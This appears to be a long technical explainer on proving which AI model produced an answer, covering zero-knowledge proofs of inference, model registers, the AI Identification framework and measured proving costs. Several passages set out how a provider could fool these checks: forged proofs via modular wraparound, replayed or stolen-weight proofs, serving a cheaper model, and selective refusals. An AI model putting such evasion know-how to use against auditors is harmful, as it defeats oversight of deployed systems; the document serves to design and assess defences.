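The prover must commit to the weights and the intermediate results before learning which of them the verifier will test. A plain Merkle tree would not be enough, because a few random checks would almost certainly miss a single changed weight among billions.

Solberg's system therefore first expands the data with a Reed–Solomon code, an error-correcting code of the kind that lets scratched CDs play. For example, the weights 3 and 5 define the line 3 + 5t. The prover records the line's values at t = 0, 1, 2 and 3, which are 3, 8, 13 and 18, and builds the Merkle tree from these four numbers. Two different lines cross at most once, so changing either weight changes at least three of the four numbers, and a few random checks are likely to find the change. The real system expands columns of up to about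 eight million values to twice their length and opens each column at 153 random places.

The provider must also commit to the intermediate results, or it could combine parts of different runs. In *NanoZK* (2026), which proves each layer of a language model separately, the provider commits to the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. The verifier checks that the commitment to each layer's output matches the commitment to the next layer's input.

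### Checking a matrix product

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, with a matrix X of intermediate results on one side and a matrix W of weights on the other. Suppose X has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and W has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product Y has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). A verifier who holds all three matrices can check Y without multiplying X by W. The verifier picks a random vector, say v = (3, 5), and computes:

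- Wv = (5×3 + 6×5, 7×3 + 8×5) = (45, 61)
- X(Wv) = (1×45 + 2×61, 3×45 + 4×61) = (167, 379)
- Yv = (19×3 + 22×5, 43×3 + 50×5) = (167, 379)

The last two lines agree. If the prover had claimed 51 instead of 50 in the bottom-right corner of Y, the last line would end in 384, and the check would fail. The check misses this error only if the second entry of the random vector is 0. For two matrices of 5,000 by 5,000, ordinary matrix multiplication takes 125 billion multiplications, while the check takes 75 million.

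The hospital doesn't hold W, so it can't compute Wv. The *sumcheck protocol* instead reduces the check to one number computed from W, which the prover can supply and prove correct using the commitment. With the same matrices, the protocol works as follows.

1. The verifier picks two random numbers, say 2 for the rows and 3 for the columns. It multiplies the rows of Y by 1 − 2 = −1 and 2, multiplies the columns by 1 − 3 = −2 and 3, and adds up all the entries. The total is 100.
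2. If Y really is XW, the same total must come from X and W. Combining the rows of X with −1 and 2 gives (5, 6), and combining the columns of W with −2 and 3 gives (8, 10). Indeed, 5×8 + 6×10 = 100. The verifier can't see the 8 and the 10.
3. The prover draws a line through each pair. The line 5 + z equals 5 at z = 0 and 6 at z = 1, and 8 + 2z equals 8 and 10. The prover multiplies the two lines and sends the result, 40 + 18z + 2z². The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 40 and 60, add up to 100.
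4. The verifier picks a random z, say 4, where the polynomial equals 144. The two lines there equal 9 and 16, and 9 × 16 = 144. The 9 comes from X. The 16 is a mixture of the secret weights, 6×5 − 9×6 − 8×7 + 12×8, and the prover uses the commitment to show that this mixture really equals 16.

Suppose the prover falsely claims 51 in the corner of Y. The total in step 1 becomes 106, so the prover needs a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 106, such as 43 + 18z + 2z². At z = 4 this polynomial equals 147, but the value computed from the weights is still 144. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two values of z, so the false claim passes only if the verifier's random z is one of those values.

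Each round halves the number of terms in the sum, so a larger matrix needs more rounds. If W has 8,192 rows, thirteen rounds are enough.

The 9 in step 4 also needs checking, because X is usually the output of an earlier layer that the hospital hasn't seen either. The 9 becomes a new claim about that layer, which the prover also has to prove. Solberg's prover repeats this backwards through the model, from the answer to the prompt, which the hospital knows.

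In this example, the verifier learned that one combination of the four secret weights equals 16. That reveals little by itself, but with enough such combinations the verifier could work out all four weights. A zero-knowledge version masks this value with random numbers, and the prover shows that the equation holds without revealing the value.

### Looking up the other steps

Some steps in a language model are not sums of products. The best known is *softmax*, which turns a list of scores into shares that add up to one. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total of the results. Exponentials are hard to express in whole-number equations, so the designer computes them all beforehand and publishes them in a table.

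Suppose the scores are 7, 5 and 2. The prover subtracts each from the highest score, which gives 0, 2 and 5, and looks these up in a table of 1,024 × e⁻ˣ, rounded to whole numbers. The entries are 1,024, 139 and 7, which total 1,170, so the shares are about 87.5%, 11.9% and 0.6%. Because the table starts at 0, the prover cannot understate the highest score. If the prover claimed it was 5, the score of 7 would give a difference of −2, which has no entry.

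The verifier must then be convinced that every value came from the table, without seeing the values. Suppose a table contains the numbers 1 to 4, and the prover used 2, 2 and 3. The prover commits to these values and to how often each table entry occurs, which is 0, 2, 1 and 0 times. Only then does the verifier pick a random number, say 10, and the prover shows that

1/(10−2) + 1/(10−2) + 1/(10−3) = 2/(10−2) + 1/(10−3).

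If the prover had used 5 instead of 3, the left side would contain 1/(10−5), and counts fixed in advance could match it only by luck. For a table of inputs and outputs, the verifier first uses more random numbers to merge each pair into a single value. Solberg's system combines all its fixed tables into one with about 67 million rows.

The prover uses the same tools to prove the choice of the next token. At temperature zero, it shows that no other token had a higher score. At higher temperatures, the seed determines which token is chosen. If the three scores above belonged to three possible tokens, the numbers 0 to 1,023 would select the first, 1,024 to 1,162 the second and 1,163 to 1,169 the third. A seed that gives 1,099 selects the second token, and the provider can't prove an answer that uses another. Solberg, who develops a competing system, writes that FlashProve doesn't check random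 choices and would accept a shortened reply as complete. Infobae's report also says that FlashProve covers only deterministic choices.

### Replacing the questions with hashes

So far, the verifier has asked random questions and the prover has answered them. A provider can't do this with each of a million customers, and an auditor may want to check a model's answer a year later. The *Fiat–Shamir transform* lets the prover compute each question by hashing everything sent up to that point. The verifier later recomputes the hashes to check that the prover answered the right questions.

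The prover must commit to the polynomial before learning z. In the matrix example, a prover who knew in advance that z would be 4 could have sent 52 − 5z + 7z². Its values at 0 and 1 add up to the false total of 106, and at z = 4 it equals 144, so it passes both checks. Under Fiat–Shamir, z depends on the hash of the polynomial, so changing the polynomial also changes z.

But the prover can now retry in private as often as it likes, so the chance of success in one attempt must be extremely small. Solberg puts it at about 2⁻¹⁰³ for each hash computed. A prover who computed 2⁶⁴ hashes (more than 18 billion billion) would still have only about one chance in 700 billion of getting a false answer accepted. This figure assumes that the hash function behaves like a truly random one. Solberg also notes that one step of his analysis combines several published theorems in a way that no published theorem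 exactly covers, though he finds a wide margin there.

### Numbers that wrap around

The equations in these proofs hold only up to multiples of a large prime number, p. The arithmetic works like a clock, on which 5 hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock. Solberg's prime is 2,130,706,433, just under 2³¹. Numbers below it fit into the 32-bit units of ordinary processors, which makes proving faster. However, an equation that holds in this arithmetic can be false for ordinary numbers.

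Some totals come close to the size limit. A sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach about 2²⁹, and the total in a softmax over a million tokens can reach 2³⁰.

Solberg gives an example of what can go wrong. Language models regularly rescale a row of numbers according to its size, which they calculate from the sum of the squares. In his system, the prover multiplies or divides this sum by a power of two to bring it between 16,384 and 65,536, then looks it up in a table. If the sum is 130,050, an honest prover divides by 4 and gets about 32,512. A dishonest prover could multiply by 16,384 instead. The product is 2,130,739,200, or p + 32,767, which becomes 32,767 on the clock and falls within the permitted range. The rest of the computation would then treat the sum of squares as about 2 instead of 130,050.

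To prevent this, the system allows the prover to multiply only if the sum is below 65,536. Solberg tested the rule with a forged proof, which the verifier rejected. After he removed the rule from both programs, the same proof passed. During development, a random search also found similar forgeries in another step, and he added a rule against them.

Even the counting in the table check can wrap around. If a prover uses the same forbidden value p times, its contributions add up to a multiple of p, which counts as zero, so the check misses it. A proof for 16,384 tokens makes about 700 billion lookups, more than 300 times p, so the system splits them into groups of at most about a billion and counts each group separately. Some earlier systems use primes so large that no intermediate value can wrap around, but their arithmetic is slower.

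### Matching a proof to a register entry

The hospital must get the commitment from the register, not from the server that sends the answers. The register must hold the commitment that the proof uses, which may differ from the digest of the model's file. Solberg's commitment, for example, covers the whole-number weights after the error-correcting code has expanded them, while a file digest covers the bytes of the published file. Both values can identify the same model, but comparing them doesn't show that they do, so the hospital couldn't check a proof against a register that held only file digests.

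*NanoZK* commits to the weights in a fixed order and layout, and the proof for each layer shows that the layer's weights belong to that commitment. If the register computed its identifier in the same way, the same value could be used to check both the file and the proofs.

Solberg's register would need a second entry, a digest of the scales, the lookup tables and everything else in the computation apart from the weights. Without it, a provider could commit to the right weights and then use a false table of exponentials.

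If the weights are open, nobody has to trust the register, because anyone can run the published conversion program and recompute both entries. For a model with 32 billion weights, the conversion takes less than four minutes on one graphics processor. But the program uses floating-point arithmetic, and Solberg warns that it may round a few weights differently on other hardware. The commitment would then not match, and an honest provider might appear to be cheating. Publishing the converted weights as well would avoid this, since anyone could then recompute the commitment exactly.

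A company that keeps its weights secret needs a *hiding* commitment, which mixes in random numbers, as in the football example. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which describes a system for proving how a company trained a model, gives one reason. Quantised weights have few possible values, so without the random numbers an outsider could confirm a guess about a row of weights, such as that it came from a competitor's published model.

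The other reason is that each proof opens parts of the commitment. In the line example, any two of the four recorded numbers are enough to work out both weights. In Solberg's system, about 19,000 proofs would reveal enough to recover every weight, and a busy service answers that many requests in minutes. He therefore recommends the current version only for open-weight models.

FlashProve's commitment hides the weights for only a limited number of proofs. According to Help Net Security, the provider has to make a new commitment after roughly 16 million requests. Each new commitment would need its own entry in the register, along with some evidence that the weights had not changed. Song proposes a commitment that has no such limit, because the prover opens the parts inside the proof, where nobody sees them.

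Outsiders can't recompute a hiding commitment, which also creates a problem for the register. An auditor with access to the weights could recompute it and sign the result if the provider also disclosed the random numbers. Solberg's soundness argument also assumes that every committed weight lies between −127 and 127. Anyone can check this for an open model, but the provider of a closed model would have to prove it once for each release, and Solberg has not built that proof.

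### Tying test results to later answers

An auditor without access to the weights can still check that the committed model produced the test answers, by demanding a proof for each one. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) built such a system in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. A *zkSNARK* is a short zero-knowledge proof that needs no back-and-forth between prover and verifier. The researchers had in mind cheating similar to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, where a company trains a careful AI model, publishes its safety results and then serves a different model that performs better.

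The method has four steps. The provider first converts the model into equations that also compute a hash of its weights. It runs the model on the test questions in the ordinary way. It then makes a proof for each answer, and each proof includes the hash. Later, a customer who doubts an answer can challenge the provider to prove it, and the new proof must contain the same hash as the test proofs.

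The provider can publish the proofs in a bundle or make a further proof that reveals only the final score. With the bundle, anyone can calculate other measures from the same answers. South and colleagues mention face recognition, where a good overall score can hide much worse results for some groups of people. But a competitor could use the published answers to train an imitation. The bundle seems better for a safety audit, because an auditor rarely knows in advance which measure will matter.

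South and colleagues tried the method on eight kinds of model. A proof took 0.1 seconds for a regression with about 30 weights and 46 minutes for a language model with 250,000 weights, a tiny number by current standards. The language model needed a separate proof for each token, although several computers could make the proofs at the same time. For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the proofs for the whole test took up less than 100 megabytes.

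Because proofs are slow, South and colleagues suggest that the provider "predict, then prove" by sending the answer at once and the proof later, or only when someone asks. Random challenges can catch a provider that swaps models. If a provider sends a tenth of its requests to a cheaper model, and the hospital challenges 30 answers at random, the chance that all 30 came from the registered model is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.

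A late proof is slightly weaker evidence. It shows that the provider has a model with the right hash that gives this answer to this prompt, but not that the provider used that model at the time. For a long text, this hardly matters, since two models would almost never write the same 500 words. For a one-word diagnosis, a cheaper model would often agree with the registered one, so the provider could run the registered model only when challenged. The hospital would lose little when the two models agreed, because it received the answer it paid for, and the provider would still fail the challenge whenever they disagreed. However, South and colleagues allow for small rounding differences, so a very similar model might sometimes pass.

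The design stops the provider from giving the auditor one model and registering another, which is one of the false entries a ledger can't detect. The test results and the later answers carry the same hash, and the provider can't prove either with a different model. However, the zkSNARK requires trust in public starting values, which many participants created together from secret random numbers. If all of them had kept their secrets and pooled them, they could forge proofs. Solberg's system relies on hash functions and has no such values.

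### What a valid proof leaves open

South and colleagues point out that a provider could serve a model that passed a test because its developer trained it on the test questions, and every proof would still be valid. A proof of inference also does not show where the weights came from. Proving that a company trained a model with or without certain data requires a separate *proof of training*, the subject of *zkLLMPoT*. The committed weights need not belong to a real language model. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) describes weights that make the proved computation trivial. The hospital is safe from this attack only if someone it trusts has tested the model behind the commitment.

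Solberg requires the customer to see all the text that the model received, including any hidden prompt, and to reject a proof about any other text. This is simple and safe, but many companies want to keep their prompts secret. Song's commitment also covers the hidden prompts, so the provider can prove that it used them without revealing them. The hospital then knows that the model received the registered prompt, but only an auditor who has read the prompt can say whether it contains anything objectionable.

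Many services also run other programs around the model. One may block certain requests, another may shorten the model's reasoning before the customer sees it, and a search tool may add web pages to the prompt. Song's first version leaves out filters and summaries made by other models, and no version checks whether what a tool returns is true. A provider could commit to each additional model and prove its work separately. Until then, a proof covers only the registered model's part of the service.

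The provider can also refuse to answer. With random sampling, it could report an error whenever it disliked an answer, then wait for the customer to try again with a new random number. Each answer the customer received would have a valid proof, but the provider would have chosen which answers to send. Solberg suggests that customers count refusals for each prompt. Some refusals may be honest, because his whole-number model has no defined result if an intermediate value grows too large. He found no such case in about 3.5 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 sequences designed to cause one, though someone who knows the weights might be able to construct a sequence that does.

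Finally, the guarantee applies to the protocol on paper, not necessarily to the program the customer runs. Anthropic proved the properties of FlashProve's protocol in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and wrote a slow verifier in Lean and a fast one in C++. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof. But according to Help Net Security, Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code describe the same system, so someone has to compare them by hand. Infobae adds that the time FlashProve takes to make a proof could reveal something about the weights, a risk that Anthropic did not address in this version.

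## A proposed scheme that combines digest, ledger and proof

In *AI Identification*, published in the journal *Sustainability* in February 2026, Di Kevin Gao, Jingdao Chen and Shahram Rahimi proposed a framework that combines most of these tools. A provider derives an identifier from a model's weights, and an authority records it on a ledger. At later checkpoints, the deployed system produces a zero-knowledge proof that it holds the registered weights. They did not build or test the framework.

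### From weights to identifier

The provider writes the weights to a file, W, in a fixed order and hashes it:

H = SHA-256(W).

It then puts a code for the company in front of H and hashes the result:

AI-ID = SHA-256(company code, H).

Gao and colleagues call H the primary hash. They add the company code to prevent two companies' identifiers from clashing, although SHA-256 already makes a clash practically impossible. The code also means that if two companies register the same open-weight model, its two AI-IDs look unrelated. A reader of the register can't tell that they belong to one model unless the register also shows H or the reader has the weights.

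A second identifier is for people to read. The example for OpenAI's GPT-4o is US-0000000A-GPT-4O-20250613-3F7X-K9. It gives the country, owner, model family, version and date, followed by four characters derived from H and a two-character checksum that catches typing errors. Four letters and digits have only about 1.7 million combinations, so an attacker could keep changing the last few weights of a tampered model until the four characters matched. This would take an ordinary computer seconds. Gao and colleagues accept that this identifier is not secure, so a customer should use it only to find the full entry.

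### The nine steps

The first five steps register the model, and the other four check it later.

1. The registration authority publishes a *smart contract*, a program that runs on a blockchain, to manage the entries.
2. The provider prepares both identifiers and signs a bundle of information about the model. It keeps the weights to itself.
3. The authority checks the bundle, signs a credential for the model and gives it the status U, for undecided.
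4. The primary hash, the readable identifier, the provider's signature, the status and a "ZKP anchor" go on the ledger. After testing, the status changes to P (pass) or F (fail), and later perhaps to X (retired). In regulated fields, only a model with a P may go into service.
5. The provider builds the credential, which includes the primary hash, into every copy of the model.
6. The rules for a valid proof, such as the required status or how far the weights may have changed, go into the proof's equations.
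7. At a checkpoint, a verifier such as the operator of a cloud platform looks up the entry and sends the deployed system a challenge.
8. The system makes a zero-knowledge proof, using its own weights as the secret input.
9. The verifier checks the proof against the AI-ID and the anchor. If the check fails, the operator can restrict the model or shut it down.

Gao and colleagues do not define the anchor. It is probably the public key for checking proofs, in which case step 6 must be completed before step 4, because the key depends on the equations. A more serious gap is that the authority never sees the weights, so it can't confirm that the primary hash it records belongs to the model it tested. The entry problem therefore remains.

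### The case for the framework

The framework gives a regulator something definite to register. Gao and colleagues compare it with *model cards*, documents that describe a model's purpose, training data and limitations, and with official guides to managing AI risk. An inspector can't tell from a model card alone whether the model in front of her is the one it describes, but she can check this with a digest and the deployed file. The ledger also shows when the authority approved a version and when it withdrew the approval, and the provider doesn't have to disclose any weights.

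The proposal is also more modest than its technologies suggest. The authority still decides which models to approve, and the ledger only preserves its decisions. Gao and colleagues would accept a permissioned ledger or any other append-only record with equally good safeguards. Each entry would take up only kilobytes, and they would ask for proofs at selected checkpoints instead of continuously. They think ordinary signatures or a statement from the platform may be enough where customers reach a model only through a trusted service.

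They expect regulated industries and large platforms to adopt the system first. If a cloud platform refused to run models without a valid registration, someone who stole a model and fine-tuned it would have trouble using it there. A lasting identifier could also save honest companies work. A hospital and an insurer that use the same version could rely on one approval instead of paying for two.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much computation hashing and proving require, or how the similarity measure responds to common changes. They expect few companies, especially small ones, to join voluntarily. They also assume that developers and regulators cooperate in good faith, and suggest that regulators might otherwise need to make site visits. Good faith is a large assumption, because a provider acting in good faith would rarely substitute a model on purpose, so the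 framework would mainly catch accidents, such as an engineer deploying the wrong version.

### What the prover has to know

Gao and colleagues give two incompatible accounts of the proof in step 8. In one, the proof does not recompute the hash of the weights, because that would be too slow. In the other, W is the prover's secret, and the proof's equations check that W hashes to H and that the company code and H hash to the AI-ID. But checking that W hashes to H requires equations for every step of the hash, which amounts to recomputing it.

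If the designer leaves out the hash of W to keep the proof fast, the equations check only that the company code and H hash to the AI-ID. The prover's only secret is then H, a 32-byte value, and anyone who knows H can make the proof. According to step 4, H is on the ledger, so a fraudster could copy it and pass the checkpoint without ever having had the model.

Elsewhere, Gao and colleagues write that outsiders see only the AI-ID. If the authority kept H off the ledger, H would work like a password, but a poor one, because step 5 puts it in every deployed copy and anyone who has the weights can compute it. An ordinary digital signature would be safer and much simpler, since the signer can keep the private key apart from the model.

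Including the hash of W would turn the scheme's proof into a proof of possession, but two faults would remain. One is that the verifier's inputs, the AI-ID and the company code, never change, so a provider could make one proof on the day of registration, delete the model, and send the same proof at every checkpoint. Adding a fresh random number from the verifier to the equations would easily prevent this.

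The scheme's other fault is that it doesn't stop a thief who leaves the stolen model unaltered. Gao and colleagues argue that a stolen model would fail verification because any alteration changes the digest, but an unaltered copy has exactly the registered weights. The company code is hardly a secret, so the thief can also make a valid proof.

### The cost of hashing the weights inside a proof

Gao and colleagues estimate that proving the hash of a model with a billion weights would take days. They assume billions of equations, proved at 10,000 to 50,000 per second. At 16 bits each, the weights fill 2 gigabytes, which SHA-256 processes in about 31 million blocks of 64 bytes.

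SHA-256 mixes each block in 64 rounds. One equation per round would give 2 billion equations, which fits the estimate. But the rounds combine 32-bit numbers bit by bit, and many proof systems need a separate equation for each bit. Even with 32 equations per round, which is low for such systems, the proof would take weeks at the same speeds.

Newer proof systems are far faster. Solberg built equations for BLAKE3, another hash function with 64-byte blocks, and ran the prover on a single graphics processor. His summary gives 2.8 microseconds per block for proving the equations alone. His detailed account gives 2.4 microseconds per block when the prover handles about 65,000 blocks together, and 1.3 microseconds per block for about 262,000. These lower figures also include the time for committing to the intermediate values and opening parts of the commitment.

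The times below are arithmetic from these rates, and nobody has measured them for a whole model.

| Assumption | Time for a billion weights |
|---|---|
| SHA-256, one equation per round, speeds from *AI Identification* | 11 hours to 2.3 days |
| SHA-256, 32 equations per round, same speeds | 15 to 74 days |
| BLAKE3 at 2.8 microseconds per block (Solberg) | 88 seconds |
| BLAKE3 at 2.4 microseconds per block | 75 seconds |
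| BLAKE3 at 1.3 microseconds per block | 41 seconds |

The BLAKE3 times leave out several things. Even the lower rates exclude a final proof shared by all the batches. Solberg has not yet built the part that links each block's result to the next. Without it, the prover shows only that it hashed 31 million separate blocks correctly. BLAKE3 also needs a few per cent more steps to join the pieces of a large file. The proof is not zero-knowledge, and SHA-256 would need different, and probably more, equations.

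Even if all this made the work ten times slower, the proof would take 7 to 15 minutes. For Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights, the rates of 1.3 and 2.8 microseconds give about 4.5 and 10 hours without that tenfold slowdown. That is too slow to run for every answer but tolerable for an occasional checkpoint. The estimate of days was probably too low for the older tools and is much too high for the newer ones.

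This weakens the framework's main reason for proving only possession. Gao and colleagues write that published tools for proving a model's computations can't handle more than about 10 to 50 million weights, but Solberg's system proves the answers of models with more than 30 billion. It never hashes the weights inside the proof, because its commitment works with the proof's equations. Hashing a billion weights with BLAKE3 inside a proof would require the prover to commit to about 167 billion numbers, 1.4 times as many as Solberg's prover needs for 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights. By this rough measure, a proof of possession based on an ordinary digest can require more computation than a proof of inference, though it establishes less.

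### Holding a model without using it

A provider could keep the registered weights on one machine used only to make proofs, and send every customer's prompt to a cheaper model on another. It would still pass each checkpoint with valid proofs, because it does hold the registered weights.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge most of this, writing that their proof covers possession and does not authenticate individual answers. But in step 9 they conclude from a valid proof that the running system is registered and that nobody has tampered with it, which doesn't follow. The proof doesn't establish even the loading link, because the weights used in the proof need not be the weights in the server's memory.

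Checking possession is still somewhat useful for a closed-weight model, because a reseller that claims to host the model but never received the weights would fail. Anyone can pass the check for an open-weight model by downloading the file.

A cloud platform could close part of the gap without a zero-knowledge proof by checking the file's digest as the server loads it. But large AI companies often run their own platforms, and in those cases the hospital would still have to trust the provider.

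### When the weights change

Every update changes the digest, so a provider would have to register the model again each time. Gao and colleagues think this would be too much trouble for minor updates. They compare the registered weights to the photograph on a driving licence, which stays valid while its owner ages a little. They propose using the *Lempel-Ziv Jaccard Distance*, a measure of how different two files are, to decide when a model has changed too much.

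A program reads each file from left to right and cuts it into the shortest pieces that it has not yet seen. It cuts "banana" into b, a, n and an, leaving a final a that it has already seen. It cuts "bandana" into b, a, n, d and an, again leaving a final a. The two words share four of the five different pieces, so the distance between them is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. Identical files have a distance of 0, and files with no pieces in common have a distance of 1.

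For each use, a regulator would set a threshold for how much the weights could change while the model kept its identity. If the change exceeded the threshold, the provider would have to register the model again or face a review. The program would always compare the current weights with the registered ones, not with last month's, so a long series of small updates couldn't move a model far from the original unnoticed.

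The measure is based only on a model's bytes, which can be a poor guide to its behaviour. Gao and colleagues warn that changes in file format, quantisation or *pruning* (removing less important weights) can affect the distance even if the model behaves much as before. Reversing the bytes of each number, as in the toy model earlier, would break up most of the pieces without changing any of the model's answers. Flipping a single important bit can wreck a model, but would probably leave most of the pieces the same. Gao and colleagues suggest no numerical threshold, and it's hard to see how a regulator could choose one without experiments. A later section covers similarity measures that researchers have tested on models.

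The threshold also conflicts with the proof. If a provider makes a small update that the rules allow, its running weights no longer hash to H, so it can't use them to make the proof in step 8. It could keep the old file and make the proof from that, but a cheating provider would do the same. Or the proof could show that the new weights are close enough to the registered ones, but the prover would then have to hash the old file and split both files into pieces inside the proof. Gao and colleagues mention proofs of this kind but don't estimate how much computation they would take.

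Registering every version seems simpler, since a script can hash each file and submit the entry. The authority could then use a similarity measure to decide how much of the earlier testing to repeat. If the measure were wrong about an update, the register would still identify the weights correctly.

### Proving a bank's credit scores

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) starts from proofs of inference instead. Its system, ZKMLOps, organises an audit around existing proof programs. In the main example, a bank uses a secret model to score the risk that borrowers won't repay, and an auditor wants evidence that the scores come from the approved model.

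After the auditor's request, the bank's software architect and engineer write down the purpose of the audit, the model, the proof method and the reasons for choosing it. The system then hashes everything that defines the computation, including the equations, the converted weights and any lookup tables. It also builds a Merkle tree of approved inputs, which the regulator has checked. For each score under audit, the bank proves that the committed model gives that score for an input in the tree. The auditor learns nothing about the model's weights or other inner workings.

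This is better evidence than possession because it ties particular scores to particular weights. The identifier also covers more than the AI-ID does, so it would reveal a changed lookup table. If the bank recompiles or recalibrates the model, or changes any weight, the earlier proofs no longer apply.

Scaramuzza and colleagues acknowledge a remaining "deployment integrity gap", which is that the bank could use the approved model for the audit and a different one for its customers. The list of approved inputs makes this fairly easy, because real borrowers are not on it. Scaramuzza and colleagues suggest three remedies: remote attestation, a signed log of every model the server loads, or a chain of digests that covers every input and score and ties them to the commitment. The log and the chain would still depend on the bank to record what it really did, unless someone checked them against proofs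 or hardware.

Scaramuzza and colleagues tested the system on small models. For a credit model with about 7,800 weights, the bank took 0.74 seconds to produce the proof, the auditor took 0.15 seconds to check it, and the proof filled about 21 kilobytes. They also tested five versions of an image-recognition network with 0.4 to 3.5 million weights. The proving time stayed close to 7.8 seconds, although the largest version does about thirty times as many multiplications as the smallest. They explain that the program padded all five sets of equations to the same size. The results therefore show that the software can handle larger models, but give little evidence of how proving time grows with model size.

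### Identifiers for agents

None of this shows who is responsible for a particular copy of a model. The question matters most for *agents*, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks, such as trading, with little supervision. A thousand agents may run on the same weights and so have the same digest. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the digest as only a partial identifier and also gives each agent a *decentralised identifier*, or DID.

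A DID is derived from a public key, so no central authority has to issue it. A public registry, usually a blockchain, links the DID to a short document that contains the key. To check an agent, a verifier sends it a message, which the agent signs with its private key. If the verifier uses a new message each time, an old signature can't be reused. A thief who copied the weights but not the private key couldn't sign the message either, so these signatures would fix both the replay and theft problems in the AI-ID scheme.

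Ramil and colleagues attach three more kinds of information to the DID: the model's digest and version, measurements of the agent's behaviour, and a signed authorisation from its owner. In one example, an owner called Alice lets a trading agent make trades of up to $50,000 during 2025. If the agent causes a loss, the authorisation shows who is responsible, and a trading platform can reject any trade above the limit.

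The signature shows that the agent controls the key, but its operator could replace the model and keep the key. Ramil and colleagues write that a version number would expose an agent that secretly ran version 3.0-beta instead of the approved 2.1, but this works only if the operator reports the version truthfully. They rely on the agent's behaviour to detect other changes. For example, if the documentation specifies answers within 200 milliseconds and the agent takes 220 over thirty days, the system raises a flag.

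A slow answer is weak evidence of substitution, because a busy server could also cause it and a cheaper model would probably be faster. Ramil and colleagues intend verifiers to combine several measurements, including how often the agent refuses requests, and to allow for normal variation. This should catch careless substitutions, but a careful operator could choose a replacement that matches the published figures. Their design does not include secure hardware, so it has no direct check of which weights the server has loaded.

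## Measured cost and accuracy of zero-knowledge proofs

A proof of inference is the only evidence so far that ties a particular answer to the registered weights. Whether a hospital could get one depends on how much computation it takes to produce, and on how much the provider must change the model to make its answers provable. In 2024, one of the best published systems took 13 minutes to prove 2,048 tokens from a model with 13 billion weights. By November 2026, two groups had cut the time per weight and token by a factor of roughly 40 to 60, partly by using faster hardware. Producing a proof still takes dozens of times as long as generating the answer it covers.

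### From GPT-2 to models in commercial use

Early work concentrated on GPT-2, a language model whose smallest version has 124 million weights. According to *NanoZK*, a general-purpose system called ZKML took about an hour to prove one run of GPT-2 on an ordinary processor. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *zkGPT*, cut this to under 25 seconds and claimed a speed-up of about 185 times. These figures are consistent, since Solberg quotes 21.8 seconds for zkGPT, and 185 times that is about 67 minutes.

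Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) object in *DeepProve* that zkGPT was only a partial implementation for a single token. Their system proves every token of a reply, at about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, a newer model from Google. Dividing the work among several machines raised the rate to 1,855 tokens a minute.

The 13-billion-weight result comes from zkLLM, a 2024 system. Even in February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* reported that a method that splits the data among several computers, so that none of them can read it, was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge proof for one pass through a 7-billion-weight model.

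*OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) builds its proofs from reusable parts, one for each kind of operation. It reports proofs that are smaller and take less computation to check than those of earlier systems. The paper's summary gives no times or sizes, so OpenLLM is not in the table below.

| System | Model | Tokens | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Weights hidden? |
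|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML (2024) | GPT-2 | – | 32-thread processor | About 1 hour | – | – | Yes |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 2,048 | One A100 | 803 s | – | – | Yes |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | 1, according to its critics | 16-core processor | 21.8 s | – | – | Yes |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2 | Whole reply | – | 0.34 s per token | – | 1 to 3.7 s | Yes |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3 | Whole reply | – | 0.70 s per token | – | 1 to 3.7 s | Yes |
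| *NanoZK* (2026) | One small layer, width 128 | – | One processor | 94 s | About 6 KB | About 2 s | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 24 × 1,024 | One H100 | 223 s | 18.8 MB per request | 17 to 21 s per request | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | One RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 135 MiB | 19 s | No |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | One RTX PRO 6000 | 398 s | 346 MiB | 40 s | No |
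| FlashProve-Next (2026) | Qwen3-0.6B | – | One RTX 6000D | 450 s | 8 MiB | – | Intended, but not yet proved |

The A100, H100 and RTX models are Nvidia graphics processors, and a MiB is about 1.05 MB. Each system's developers measured their own system. The ZKML figures are as quoted in *NanoZK*, and those for zkLLM and zkGPT are as quoted by Solberg. He also gives the batch time for FlashProve, which comes from Anthropic's own paper.

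### Why the rows can't be ranked

Tokens proved per second is not a sound basis for ranking these systems by speed, because their token counts are not comparable. Sable's 4,096 tokens are a prompt of about 4,080 followed by 16 generated ones, and the proof covers all 16. FlashProve's 24 requests contain 24,576 tokens, but under its default rule the proofs check only 24 of them, one per request.

The proofs also differ in whether they hide the weights and how much of the computation they cover. zkLLM and FlashProve do the extra work needed to hide the weights, but Sable doesn't. Gailly and colleagues say that zkLLM covers only certain parts of the computation, such as the softmax.

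The table excludes preparation time. The provider must first commit to the model, which takes 16 minutes for zkLLM's largest model and 39 minutes for FlashProve's. Solberg's software also takes about 24 minutes to compile the first time it runs on a new machine.

To allow for the size of the model, Solberg divides each proving time by the number of weights and the number of tokens. zkLLM takes 30 trillionths of a second per weight per token, FlashProve takes 0.56, and Sable takes between 0.48 and 0.75 on Qwen2.5-32B. Some of the gain comes from hardware, since his graphics processor has 3.5 times as many cores as the A100, and they run faster.

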